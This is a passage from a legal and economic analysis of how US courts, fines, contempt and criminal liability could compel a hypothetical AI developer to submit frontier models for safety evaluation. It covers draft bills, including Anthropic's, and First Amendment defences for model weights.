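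D could still rely on *Hecht*, since the 1942 price-control law also used "shall" and let the court choose some "other order". But that law didn't mention irreparable harm or specify that the other order had to require compliance. Under section 8(m)(2), a judge who found that D was about to release a suspended model could perhaps choose the wording or timetable of an order, but could hardly refuse to issue one.

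D might instead attack the emergency order itself. Section 8(k)(5) prevents a company from reopening the validity of a *final* order in an enforcement case, but it doesn't mention provisional orders. D would argue that Congress deliberately left that defence open for provisional orders. The government would reply that hearing the defence would amount to the early review that section 8(k)(1) forbids. The government's reading is better, because otherwise D could get early review by threatening to disobey, but adding a sentence to the bill would settle the point.

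The Act's other injunction clauses, in sections 4(j) and 5(p), are much weaker. They let the Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in to the Act's reporting system, sue for an injunction "ensuring compliance". Neither clause mentions irreparable harm, so after *Starbucks* the ordinary test would apply. The contrast with section 8 makes this almost certain, because courts assume Congress acts deliberately when it includes a rule in one section and omits it from another.

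D refuses to retain an independent assessor. The assessment duty is in section 5, so the government would have to prove irreparable harm to get a quick order enforcing it. It could argue that each day without an assessor exposes the public to unknown risks. D would answer that Congress gave developers at least a year to hire one, so it can't have thought a few weeks' delay would cause irreparable harm.

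Congress could fix this by copying the wording of section 8(m)(2) into section 5, along with a ban on release without an assessment.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would require a judge's approval before the government could stop any model. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises its terms. The Commerce Department could ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model if it found a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. These are the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model.

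The FRONTIER Act uses the same Washington court, but only after the Secretary of Commerce has stopped the model. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available until the government persuades a judge to stop it.

Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would provide the information. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026), only then could the department go to court. If the text means this, a developer could prevent the lawsuit by refusing to let an evaluator in. Reuters describes Commerce as acting on its own determination, which would leave it free to use other evidence. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, described the aim as a request to a court "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment", which doesn't settle which account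 is correct.

#### The case for a judge

Cimino defended the draft on 18 October. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should apply a meaningful standard to prevent abuse, but not one so high that nobody ever uses the power. He compared the procedure to existing emergency rules on workplace safety and chemicals.

Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse of the shutdown power. Four months earlier, the Commerce Department had taken its two best models offline with a letter that no judge had seen. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. But he saw why someone who took safety seriously might still limit the shutdown power, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily misuse it. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) collected this and other reactions in *Leaked Anthropic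 Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

#### The case against

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objected more to what the government would have to prove than to the role of the judge. Commerce would need a detailed determination that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would give that determination no deference. The draft also told the court to consider the harm of a suspension to the developer, but did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin concluded that a court might find it harder to block a model than under existing law. The draft would also stop states from suspending models themselves.

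In a second post, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz argued that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be reversed. The post also argued that Cimino's comparison to the workplace safety law undercuts his own position, because that law lets the government get a restraining order against an imminent danger without notifying the employer. This procedure is much closer to immediate suspension than to the long proof Calvin described.

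The comparison suggests that requiring a judge's order is a smaller obstacle than either side implies. Federal judges can issue restraining orders within hours. The government would lose in D's case because it would have to prove an imminent catastrophe, with no allowance for D withholding the evidence. If the court only had to decide whether D had completed a required evaluation, a judge could do so in an afternoon, and D would still be protected against a vindictive official.

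#### Revisions and the Senate talks

Cimino promised that Anthropic would rewrite the section overriding state laws, reconsider the risk thresholds and find ways to prevent developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. He also said that the draft already let a court halt internal use of a model, and that it wouldn't replace export controls. The claim about export controls is hard to reconcile with the ban on suspensions by any other agency, and it would leave open whether Commerce could repeat its June order. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised text since.

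Senators have been arguing over the same question. In September, negotiators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed letting the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) also reported that they were considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model, and that companies could challenge the decision there. These details leave open whether a judge would approve the block beforehand or review it afterwards. For an open-weight release, that choice would determine whether the block could work.

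Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Punchbowl's sources, cited in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic had objected to giving Commerce an "ongoing injunction power". Nobody has published the clause, so it is unclear whether the phrase meant repeated trips to court or an order that would stay in place indefinitely.

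### Three stem-cell clinics

The FDA's lawsuits against stem-cell clinics show how long a court can take when a company says the law doesn't cover it. Without FDA approval, the clinics took cells from patients, processed them and injected them back to treat conditions such as arthritis. The government accused the clinics of adulterating and misbranding drugs, because they hadn't followed drug-manufacturing rules and their products lacked adequate directions for use. Each clinic replied that it wasn't making a drug.

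Regenerative Sciences, in Colorado, grew cells from bone marrow in a laboratory before injecting them. It argued that this was the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and that everything happened inside Colorado. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed because the injected mixture was meant to treat disease, which made it a drug, and contained an antibiotic from another state.

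US Stem Cell Clinic, in Florida, extracted cells from patients' fat. Three women lost much or all of their sight after the clinic injected such cells into their eyes in 2015. The clinic relied on an exception for doctors who remove tissue and return it to the same patient during the same surgery. The appeals court held that the exception didn't apply, because the clinic removed fat and put back something different.

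California Stem Cell Treatment Center used a similar process and relied on the same exception. In its case, the trial judge agreed with the clinic, finding that the cells themselves were unaltered and that the treatment was surgery. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision and sent the case back.

| Clinic | Government sued | Trial court ruled | Appeals court ruled | Complaint to appeal ruling | Sales meanwhile |
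|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerative Sciences | August 2010 | July 2012, for the government | February 2014, for the government | 3 years 6 months | Stopped in the US; the treatment moved to the Cayman Islands |
| US Stem Cell Clinic | May 2018 | June 2019, for the government | June 2021, for the government | About 3 years 1 month | Continued until the trial court ruled |
| California Stem Cell Treatment Center | May 2018 | August 2022, for the clinic | September 2024, for the government | 6 years 4 months | Continued |

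The government won all three appeals without having to prove that the treatments were dangerous. But it sought permanent injunctions, and no court ordered a clinic to stop before deciding the merits. The slow pace was therefore partly the government's choice. A preliminary injunction might have stopped the Florida clinic a year earlier. In California, a motion for one would probably have failed, because the judge who later ruled for the clinic would have decided whether the government was likely to win.

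D could make the same kind of defence, arguing that its model falls below the computing threshold or that its launch is only a research preview. D could sell several generations of models before a final ruling, so the government would need a preliminary order. A judge might refuse to grant one if they thought it was a close question whether the requirements covered D's release.

### Contempt

An injunction is unlikely to stop D unless D fears the consequences of ignoring it. If D releases the model anyway, the government can ask the judge to hold D in civil contempt, but it must prove by clear and convincing evidence that D broke the order. D can avoid civil contempt if there was a fair ground for doubt about whether the order covered D's conduct. The government's lawyers should therefore draft the order precisely, identifying the model and any modified versions and listing each way of making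 them available.

If D violates a judge's order, it can't defend itself by arguing that the law never applied to it. In 1946 the United Mine Workers went on strike despite a restraining order, arguing that the court had no power to issue one. The next year the Supreme Court upheld the union's contempt conviction, holding that the union had to obey the order while the courts decided whether that was true. D's proper course would be to appeal and ask for a stay, which would suspend the order in the meantime.

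*Civil contempt* is meant to make the company obey. The judge can impose a fine that grows each day and stops when the company complies, or jail the executives responsible until they give the necessary instructions. In 1988, Yonkers, New York, refused to pass a housing measure it had agreed to in a desegregation case, so the judge fined the city $100 on the first day and doubled the fine every day after that. The council gave in when the fine was approaching $1 million a day.

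*Criminal contempt* punishes disobedience that has already happened, and the defendant gets most of the protections of a criminal trial. It can be hard to distinguish from civil contempt. In a 1994 case about a violent miners' strike, the Supreme Court threw out $52 million in fines because the trial judge had treated them as civil. The union had broken a complicated set of rules over many months, so it should have had a jury. A judge would be safer giving D one simple command, such as "switch the model off", and fining D for each day it leaves the model on.

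Courts take longer to deal with grudging compliance than with open defiance. In 2021 a judge ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. After its appeals, Apple allowed this in January 2024 but charged a commission of up to 27% on those purchases and added warning screens. The judge did not find Apple in contempt until April 2025. D might similarly withdraw its model from the public but keep it available to thousands of "research partners".

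Civil contempt can do very little about an open-weight release, because D can't withdraw other people's copies. The court's only remaining option would be to punish D after a trial.

### Developer D's ten days in court

Suppose Congress has banned the release of unevaluated models but hasn't changed the ordinary test for injunctions. D announces its release on day 0. The regulator sends the Justice Department D's written refusal, the announcement, test results for D's previous model, and a sworn statement from a government tester on the dangers the missing evaluation would have examined. The department files on day 3, and a judge hears both sides on day 4.

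At this point, the government should ask only for a 14-day restraining order and immediate access to the model for its testers. A judge who would hesitate to ban a product on thin evidence may be willing to delay it for two weeks to get better evidence. If the judge extends the order once, it can last until about day 32, which leaves time for the 21 days of testing in Senator Warner's bill before the hearing on a preliminary injunction. By then the government would have test results, or proof that D had disobeyed a court order to provide access. If D had disobeyed, the judge could treat disputed facts about the model's dangers as established against D.

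If the judge refuses the restraining order, the government can ask an appeals court to step in. Appeals courts rarely hear such requests, but make exceptions when waiting would decide the whole case. If that fails too, D launches on day 10 and the lawsuit continues. A hosted model might still be taken offline months later.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would do better to start with an emergency order. If the Secretary of Commerce delivered one on day 4 and D said the next day that it would release the model anyway, the Attorney General could sue at once, because section 8(m)(2) covers a company that is "about to violate" an order. The judge would mainly have to decide whether the order existed and whether D really intended to release the model. An injunction by day 7 seems realistic, and D and its executives would then risk contempt by releasing the model.

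For open weights, the government would have to ask for the first order without telling D, for the same reason the Secretary might skip notice of an emergency order. Judges grant secret orders when notice would defeat their purpose, as when counterfeiters would hide their stock. But D is a known company that has announced its plans openly, and any order against publishing is open to the constitutional objection to prior restraint. The judge would want evidence that D was likely to bring the release forward, such as an internal message or a history of launching early. Without it, the judge would probably insist on calling D's lawyers first.

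## Fines, prison and the price of refusing

Developer D may decide that breaking the law is worth the money. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard analysis of this choice in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), in which a potential offender compares the gain from the offence with the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. If D expects to gain $100 million by releasing its model without an evaluation, and thinks it has a one-in-four chance of having to pay the fine, the fine must exceed $400 million to deter it.

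The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in 2013 and found that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more reliably than the severity of the sentence, although most of those studies concern street crime. This doesn't quite fit Becker's formula, in which a large fine that the government rarely collects deters as well as a small one that it always collects. D has refused openly, so the government has already caught it, but it is uncertain whether the government will sue, win and collect.

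### What a day of refusal costs

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Suppose D's revenue is about the same, $17 billion a quarter or roughly $185 million a day. The table shows how long D would take to bring in the amount of each penalty.

| Violation | Penalty | Time D takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
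| FRONTIER Act: no disclosure statement | $10,000 a day | 5 seconds |
| S. 5061: no access for the NSA | At least $100,000 a day | 47 seconds |
| S. 2938: no part in the testing programme | At least $1 million a day | 8 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act: refusing an IVO | Up to $1 million a day | 8 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act: breaching an emergency order | Up to $10 million a day | 78 minutes |
| EU AI Act: refusing documents or access | Up to 3% of annual turnover, once | 11 days |

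The two Senate amounts are minimums with no stated maximum, while the larger amounts in the FRONTIER Act are maximums, so on paper S. 2938 could produce the largest American fine. But under S. 2938 a violator "shall be fined", which is how Congress usually words a criminal statute, and the bill doesn't call the fine a civil penalty. If a court treated the fine as criminal, the government would have to prove the violation beyond reasonable doubt. The jury would also have to decide how many days the violation lasted, because the Supreme Court required that in a 2012 case about a gas company that had stored mercury illegally.

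Under S. 5061, a U.S. Senate bill, the daily fine applies for as long as a model is available without the NSA's security guidance, which the agency writes after testing. A developer that gave access late and kept selling the model would keep paying, even after granting access, until the agency finished its guidance, however long that took.

Under the FRONTIER Act, D could owe several penalties at once, such as for having no IVO, no annual audit and no transparency report. Five violations would cost up to $5 million a day, which D earns in under 40 minutes. The government could also try to count each customer as a violation. In 1981 an appeals court let it count almost 18 million letters from Reader's Digest as separate violations, though the total penalty was only $1.75 million, or about ten cents a letter.

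The EU maximum looks by far the most serious, at about $2 billion for a company with D's current revenue. However, Article 101 of the AI Act uses turnover in the preceding financial year, which can be far below current revenue for a company growing this fast. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). If D had earned $5 billion in the preceding year, the maximum would be $150 million, less than one day of its current revenue.

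### What D gains by refusing

Total revenue overstates the gain, because D's older models would earn money whether or not it released the new one. Suppose the new model adds 10% to revenue, or $18.5 million a day. Some of that would go toward the cost of serving customers. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same quarter, about 58% of its revenue. If D spends a similar share, it keeps just under $8 million a day. The real figure is probably higher, since some of Anthropic's computing goes into training rather than serving customers.

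On these figures, the $10 million maximum fine for breaching an emergency order outweighs D's gain only if D is fairly sure of having to pay it. At a 50% chance of paying, the expected cost falls to $5 million a day, which is less than D gains. The $1 million maximum for refusing an IVO is too small to deter D even if the government always collects it.

The calculation changes again if D could have released the model legally after a short delay. If an evaluation takes 21 days and the model passes, refusing earns D three extra weeks of sales, worth about $160 million. A fine of $1 million a day exceeds that after a little more than five months, provided it keeps running until D complies. A modest daily fine can therefore deter a developer that expects to pass. It has less effect on a developer that expects to fail, because complying would mean losing all the model's future profits.

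Executives may also care more about the share price than about three weeks of sales. If investors value D at $1 trillion and a successful launch raises that by 1%, shareholders gain $10 billion, enough to pay the FRONTIER Act's highest fine for 1,000 days. A provisional order followed by one final order can last only about 135 days, so D would owe at most $1.35 billion for defying both, about a week's revenue.

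### Juries and collection

An American agency often can't make a company pay a fine without going to court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm $300,000 after a hearing before its own judge. The US Supreme Court held that the Seventh Amendment, which preserves jury trials in many civil cases, entitled them to a jury. The Court reasoned that civil penalties are meant to punish, which had been the role of courts with juries, and that securities fraud closely resembles the fraud claims those courts had long heard.

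The ruling left some room for agencies. The Court has an exception for "public rights", covering matters such as taxes and immigration, and in 1977 it let an agency fine employers without a jury for breaking workplace-safety rules. An AI regulator could argue that a case over withholding a model from testers is just as unlike a traditional lawsuit. Building a statute on that argument would be risky, because in *Jarkesy* the Court treated the kind of remedy as the most important factor and told courts to apply the exception with care.

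The Court returned to agency fines on 4 June 2026 in *FCC v. AT&T*. The Federal Communications Commission had fined AT&T $57 million and Verizon $47 million over their handling of customers' location data. The Court upheld the procedure by 8 votes to 1, because the orders didn't oblige the companies to pay anything. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that a company can ignore such an order. The Justice Department then has five years to sue, and a jury can decide the facts afresh. Meanwhile, no interest accrues, and the agency can't hold the unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings.

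Congress could copy this procedure for AI. A regulator could then announce within weeks how much D owed, which might worry investors and customers, but D could lawfully refuse to pay until it lost in court. Radio Ink's *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect* (2026) describes a discouraging example. Fabrice Polynice has broadcast in North Miami without a licence since at least 2012, despite penalty orders going back to 2013, the latest for $2.39 million. Polynice did not dispute the facts behind that order but claimed to be unable to pay.

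The FRONTIER Act avoids the *Jarkesy* problem because the agency never imposes the fine. Under the U.S. House text, the Attorney General has to sue to obtain any civil penalty, and state attorneys general who have opted in can sue for most of them. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that in such cases the jury decides whether the defendant broke the law and the judge sets the amount.

If D admits in writing that it hired no IVO, there may be no factual dispute for a jury to decide, and the judge can rule without a trial. A coverage dispute could take much longer, because a jury might have to hear experts disagree about how much computation went into training the model. After two years of litigation, the maximum penalty for refusing an IVO would reach $730 million, about four days' revenue. The bill adds no interest, so D could earn a return on the money during the litigation.

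*Jarkesy* doesn't slow injunctions, suspensions or the loss of a licence in the same way, because these are not money penalties. This gives a legislature that wants to act within D's ten days another reason to rely on them.

### When a fine becomes a fee

A company that can pay a fine from what it earns by breaking the law may come to treat the fine as a licence fee. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports a similar effect in Israeli day-care centres. Six of ten centres started charging parents a small fine for collecting their children late. Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting apparently now felt they had paid for the time.

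Some large companies care about appearing to obey the law, but investors can be relaxed about fines. In July 2019, Facebook's share price rose on the day newspapers reported a $5 billion privacy fine, about a month of its revenue, probably because investors had expected worse.

The simplest way to stop a fine from working as a fee is to raise it the longer the refusal lasts. With a flat fine, D can calculate the cost of a six-month refusal in advance and budget for it. A fine that started at $100,000 and doubled every day would exceed D's daily revenue on the twelfth day. Judges can already impose escalating fines in contempt cases, as one did against Yonkers, but none of the AI bills includes them.

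With *forfeiture of profits*, the legislature doesn't have to guess how profitable a violation will be, because the court works out what D earned from the unlawful release and takes it away. Forfeiture alone isn't enough if D might avoid paying, because a 50% chance of losing the profits leaves D with half of them on average. The profit can also be hard to calculate. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million in a quarter when it took in $17 billion, and a developer with similar accounts could argue that its model had made no profit to forfeit. A company that gives away its model's weights may have no direct sales.

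Ordering a developer to give up the model would avoid that accounting problem. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without proper consent. Everalbum had to delete the pictures and the resulting models and algorithms. The Sanders–Casar bill would go further by letting the government seize intellectual property and assets associated with a violation, according to Tom's Guide. For a company that has spent billions training one model, seizure would be a much larger penalty than any of the daily fines.

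*Loss of contracts* can hurt a company that sells to the government. The US Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts in November 2012, two and a half years after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and lifted the suspension in March 2014 after BP accepted conditions on safety and ethics. An AI statute could make suspension automatic while a developer refuses an evaluation. The effect would depend on how much of the developer's revenue came from public contracts, and the government would have to do without the product.

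### Swarm Technologies

The satellite start-up Swarm Technologies was much more worried about losing future permits than about a fine. It planned a large network of small satellites to relay short messages from devices in remote places. In December 2017 the FCC refused permission for the first four, called SpaceBEEs, because at about 10 by 10 by 3 centimetres they might be too small for the US tracking network to follow reliably, which would make collisions harder to avoid. Swarm launched them anyway the next month on an Indian rocket.

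The FCC found out after the launch. In March 2018 it withdrew its approval for Swarm's next mission, a launch of four more satellites due in April. Its investigators also found that Swarm had exchanged signals with the first satellites from ground stations in Georgia, and had tested equipment on weather balloons without authorisation.

In a settlement that December, Swarm admitted the violations, paid $900,000, and agreed to notify the FCC before future launches and accept extended oversight. One commissioner, Michael O'Rielly, thought the payment was probably too small to deter anyone, but expected the bad publicity to do so. Swarm raised $25 million the following month. In October 2019 the FCC licensed it to operate 150 satellites, and SpaceX bought the company in 2021.

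Swarm risked more than the $900,000 and months of delay that another start-up might reasonably see as the full consequence of its refusal. During those months, the FCC could have ended the business by refusing every later application, because Swarm couldn't lawfully run a network without a licence. This explains why a young company with few resources settled within a year. None of the first four satellites had collided with anything, which must have made it easier for the regulator to forgive Swarm.

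D needs no federal licence, so it can fight one penalty case without putting future releases at risk.

### Companies that cannot pay

Most of the harm that frontier safety laws aim to prevent is far larger than any fine. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company has little financial reason to care about harm beyond the value of what it owns, because it can't lose more than that. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it can't pay what a court orders.

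Suppose D is worth $1 trillion, and releasing its model without an evaluation carries a 1% chance of starting an epidemic as costly as covid-19. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that covid would cost the United States about $16 trillion. The expected harm from the release is then $160 billion. D's owners can lose at most the whole company, so their expected loss is $10 billion. If the release would earn them $20 billion, they gain by going ahead even though society as a whole loses heavily. Letting courts award higher damages would make no difference, since D couldn't pay them.

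Shavell had argued two years earlier that this is a reason to regulate conduct before any harm occurs. A fine for refusing an evaluation comes due while the company can still pay it. Anthropic held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Galaxus' *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026). That would cover a fine of $10 million a day for 36 years, although Anthropic has committed to spending $70 billion over the next twelve months. The difficulty with the proposed fines is their size, since D could pay any of them.

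Daily fines stop deterring a small developer once it owes more than it can pay. A start-up with $200 million in the bank would owe all of it after 20 days of defying an emergency order, and further days would cost it nothing more. If the company would fail without the launch, its owners have little to lose by defying the order from the start. In a liquidation, bankruptcy law also generally ranks government penalties below the claims of ordinary creditors.

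A large company could try to create the same situation by putting its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets. An emergency order would bind the parent too, since the FRONTIER Act extends those orders to affiliates. But the Act's other penalties apply to the developer that commits the violation, and American courts don't make a parent pay merely because it owns the subsidiary.

Congress could require frontier developers to deposit money before training a model and forfeit it if they refuse an evaluation. US law already makes coal companies post a bond before they mine, so that there is money to restore the land if they go bankrupt. Congress could also make insurance compulsory. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed this for AI in 2024, together with punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. An insurer would want to see test results before it agreed to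 cover a model. But no insurer could cover a $16 trillion loss, so insurance would only partly close the gap.

### Executives

A company pays its fines with shareholders' money, so the executives who chose to refuse may lose nothing. Making them personally liable gives them more reason to comply. A prison sentence falls on the executive even where the company could reimburse a fine.

American food and drug law has the strictest version of this liability. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. Some shipments were mislabelled or below strength. The jury could not agree on the company's guilt but convicted Dotterweich, and in 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. The government had to show only that Dotterweich had a responsible share in the business that sent the shipments, not that he knew about them.

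*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the rule to John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in the company's Baltimore warehouse, and the FDA wrote to Park about them, but a second inspection found that they were still there. Park argued that subordinates were in charge of cleaning and that he could rely on them. He was convicted and fined a total of $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. An executive can avoid conviction by showing that it was impossible to prevent the violation.

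A first offence of this kind can bring up to a year in prison. Judges have rarely imposed prison terms, but in 2015 one sentenced Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg business, to three months each after salmonella from their farms made thousands of people ill. An appeals court upheld the sentences the next year, although the two men had not admitted to knowing that the eggs were contaminated.

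Under such a rule, D's chief executive could be convicted for an unlawful release they hadn't approved. This removes the incentive for executives to avoid finding out what their engineers are doing. It could also punish an executive for a mistake made several levels below them, which is harder to justify when the penalty is ten years in prison than when it is a $250 fine.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower. Anyone who *wilfully* violates an emergency order, or wilfully directs or induces someone else to, faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Wilfulness usually means the person knew the conduct was unlawful. If D's chief executive received the order and then announced the launch on television, prosecutors could easily prove wilfulness. An executive who honestly believed the order didn't cover a modified version of the model would have a better defence. One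 who left the matter to others, as Park did, would probably not be liable.

The crime also applies only once an emergency order has been issued. Refusing an IVO carries no prison sentence, no matter how long the refusal lasts, and S. 2938 and S. 5061 provide only for fines.

The Sanders–Casar bill would punish recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk and is easier to prove than wilfulness. Certain company decision-makers could receive up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what their summary calls "the corporate death penalty", which Tom's Guide describes as loss of authorisation to operate. That penalty may be hard to use, because prosecutors and judges might hesitate to close one of the country's largest employers over a missed evaluation, and D's lawyers would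 know this.

Financial law offers a more usable precedent. Since 2002, the chief executive of a listed American company has had to certify its financial reports personally. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to 10 years in prison, and doing so wilfully carries up to 20. An AI statute could ban the release of a frontier model until the chief executive had certified that the required evaluation was complete. D's chief executive could then refuse to sign, which would make the release plainly unlawful, or sign a false certification, which D's own letter to the regulator would prove false.

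## The refusing developer's constitutional defences

Developer D owes none of these penalties if a court strikes down the law that imposes them. D's lawyers would argue both that the testing duty doesn't cover D's model and that the duty is unconstitutional. Two developers, xAI and Anthropic, have made several of the likely arguments in federal court since December 2025, with mixed results.

### Permission to release as a prior restraint

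A prior restraint forbids speech before it happens instead of punishing the speaker afterwards. The developer would argue that releasing a model is speech, so a law requiring official approval before release is a prior restraint. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. The government can overcome the presumption only by proving that the speech would cause grave and immediate harm, and the developer would say nobody can prove this about an untested model.

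D would rely on *New York Times v. United States* (1971). The Supreme Court refused, by six votes to three, to grant the government injunctions stopping the *Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart, one of the six, would have allowed an injunction only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Several of the six also stressed that Congress had not authorised such injunctions. That point wouldn't help D, because a testing statute could authorise them.

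The government briefly won one of these cases in 1979, when it persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked out the design from unclassified material and interviews. The Atomic Energy Act authorised injunctions against disclosing weapons data, and Judge Robert Warren thought the article met Stewart's standard. He reasoned that wrongly granting the injunction would restrict the magazine's freedom, while wrongly refusing it could contribute to nuclear war. The injunction lasted about six months. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from a computer programmer, Charles Hansen, revealing much the same information, and the government dropped the case the next day.

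The *Progressive* case helps the government, since a model that can explain how to build a weapon resembles Morland's article more than a history of the Vietnam War. But it is one trial judge's decision, and no appeals court ruled on it. Warren could read the article, whereas the judge in D's case would have no test results. And if a rival had already published weights as capable as D's, an order against D would do as little good as the one against the magazine.

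*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) involved something closer to an open refusal. Ronald Freedman showed a film at a Baltimore cinema without submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the licensing scheme lacked three safeguards. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, any ban before the court rules must be brief, and the court must decide promptly. Freedman could challenge the scheme without having applied for a licence. D could release its model and raise the same defence when the government sued, though not if a judge had already ordered it to wait.

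If releasing a model is speech, some of the AI bills are seriously vulnerable under *Freedman*. The Sanders–Casar bill would make developers wait for approval from a department that doesn't exist yet. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order can last 45 days without a judge considering the evidence, and the developer then has to sue, whereas *Freedman* requires the government to go to court. Senator Warner's S. 5061 is less vulnerable because the developer would have to wait 21 days but no official could reject the model. Anthropic's draft bill is even less vulnerable on this point, since the government would have to go to court first.

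The government could argue that *Freedman* doesn't apply. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that Chicago didn't need *Freedman*'s safeguards when it required permits for large gatherings in parks, because officials didn't consider what anyone planned to say. A regulator would likewise say that it tests what a model can do, not which ideas it expresses. D would point out that the testers judge the model by reading its answers to questions about dangerous viruses.

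### The cases on computer code

The prior-restraint argument depends on whether releasing a model counts as speech. The closest precedents concern computer code. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, reviewed three of them and found that they protect code less broadly than the slogan "code is speech" suggests.

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a professor challenged export rules that required a licence to publish the source code of his encryption program. The Ninth Circuit held that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to explain their ideas to one another, and that the licensing rule was an unlawful prior restraint. It took no position on object code, the version that computers run. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so the decision is not binding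 precedent.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned the same export rules. The Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects it. It sent the case back to the trial judge to apply *intermediate scrutiny*. A law passes this test if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't restrict substantially more speech than necessary.

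In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the defendant had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that programmers can communicate with each other through both source code and object code, but it upheld the ban on posting the program because the law was aimed at what the program did.

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer. In 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered it to stop supplying them to the state's residents, and the legislature then made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone there without a manufacturer's licence. The company sued. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes years of procedural disputes before the Third Circuit ruled on 12 February 2026.

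The Third Circuit held that the First Amendment can cover code, but does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". A court has to look at the kind of code, its purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, the code communicates. Krause borrowed the law professor Orin Kerr's point that robbing a bank isn't speech, even if it may be the best way to teach someone how to rob one. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint didn't explain what its files did or expressed. The company had declined the trial judge's invitation to add those details.

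In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates something, or only code with further signs of expression. New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court told it to respond by 26 October (Edwards 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). A single justice can ask for a response, so the request is only weak evidence that the Court will hear the case. If it did, its answer would probably also settle much of D's argument about weights.

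### Weights, outputs and access through a server

**Publishing weights.** Weights look more like object code than source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what the developer thinks. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein makes a similar argument in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). But under the Third Circuit's test, D would only need to show that the release had some expressive use. Researchers study the internals of open models and build on one another's releases, and D could publish a technical paper with the weights. A careful complaint could therefore succeed where Defense Distributed's failed. Even then, D would probably face the intermediate scrutiny applied in *Junger* and *Corley*, and a short testing period aimed at dangerous capabilities has a good chance of passing it. An approval process without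 a deadline would be much harder to defend.

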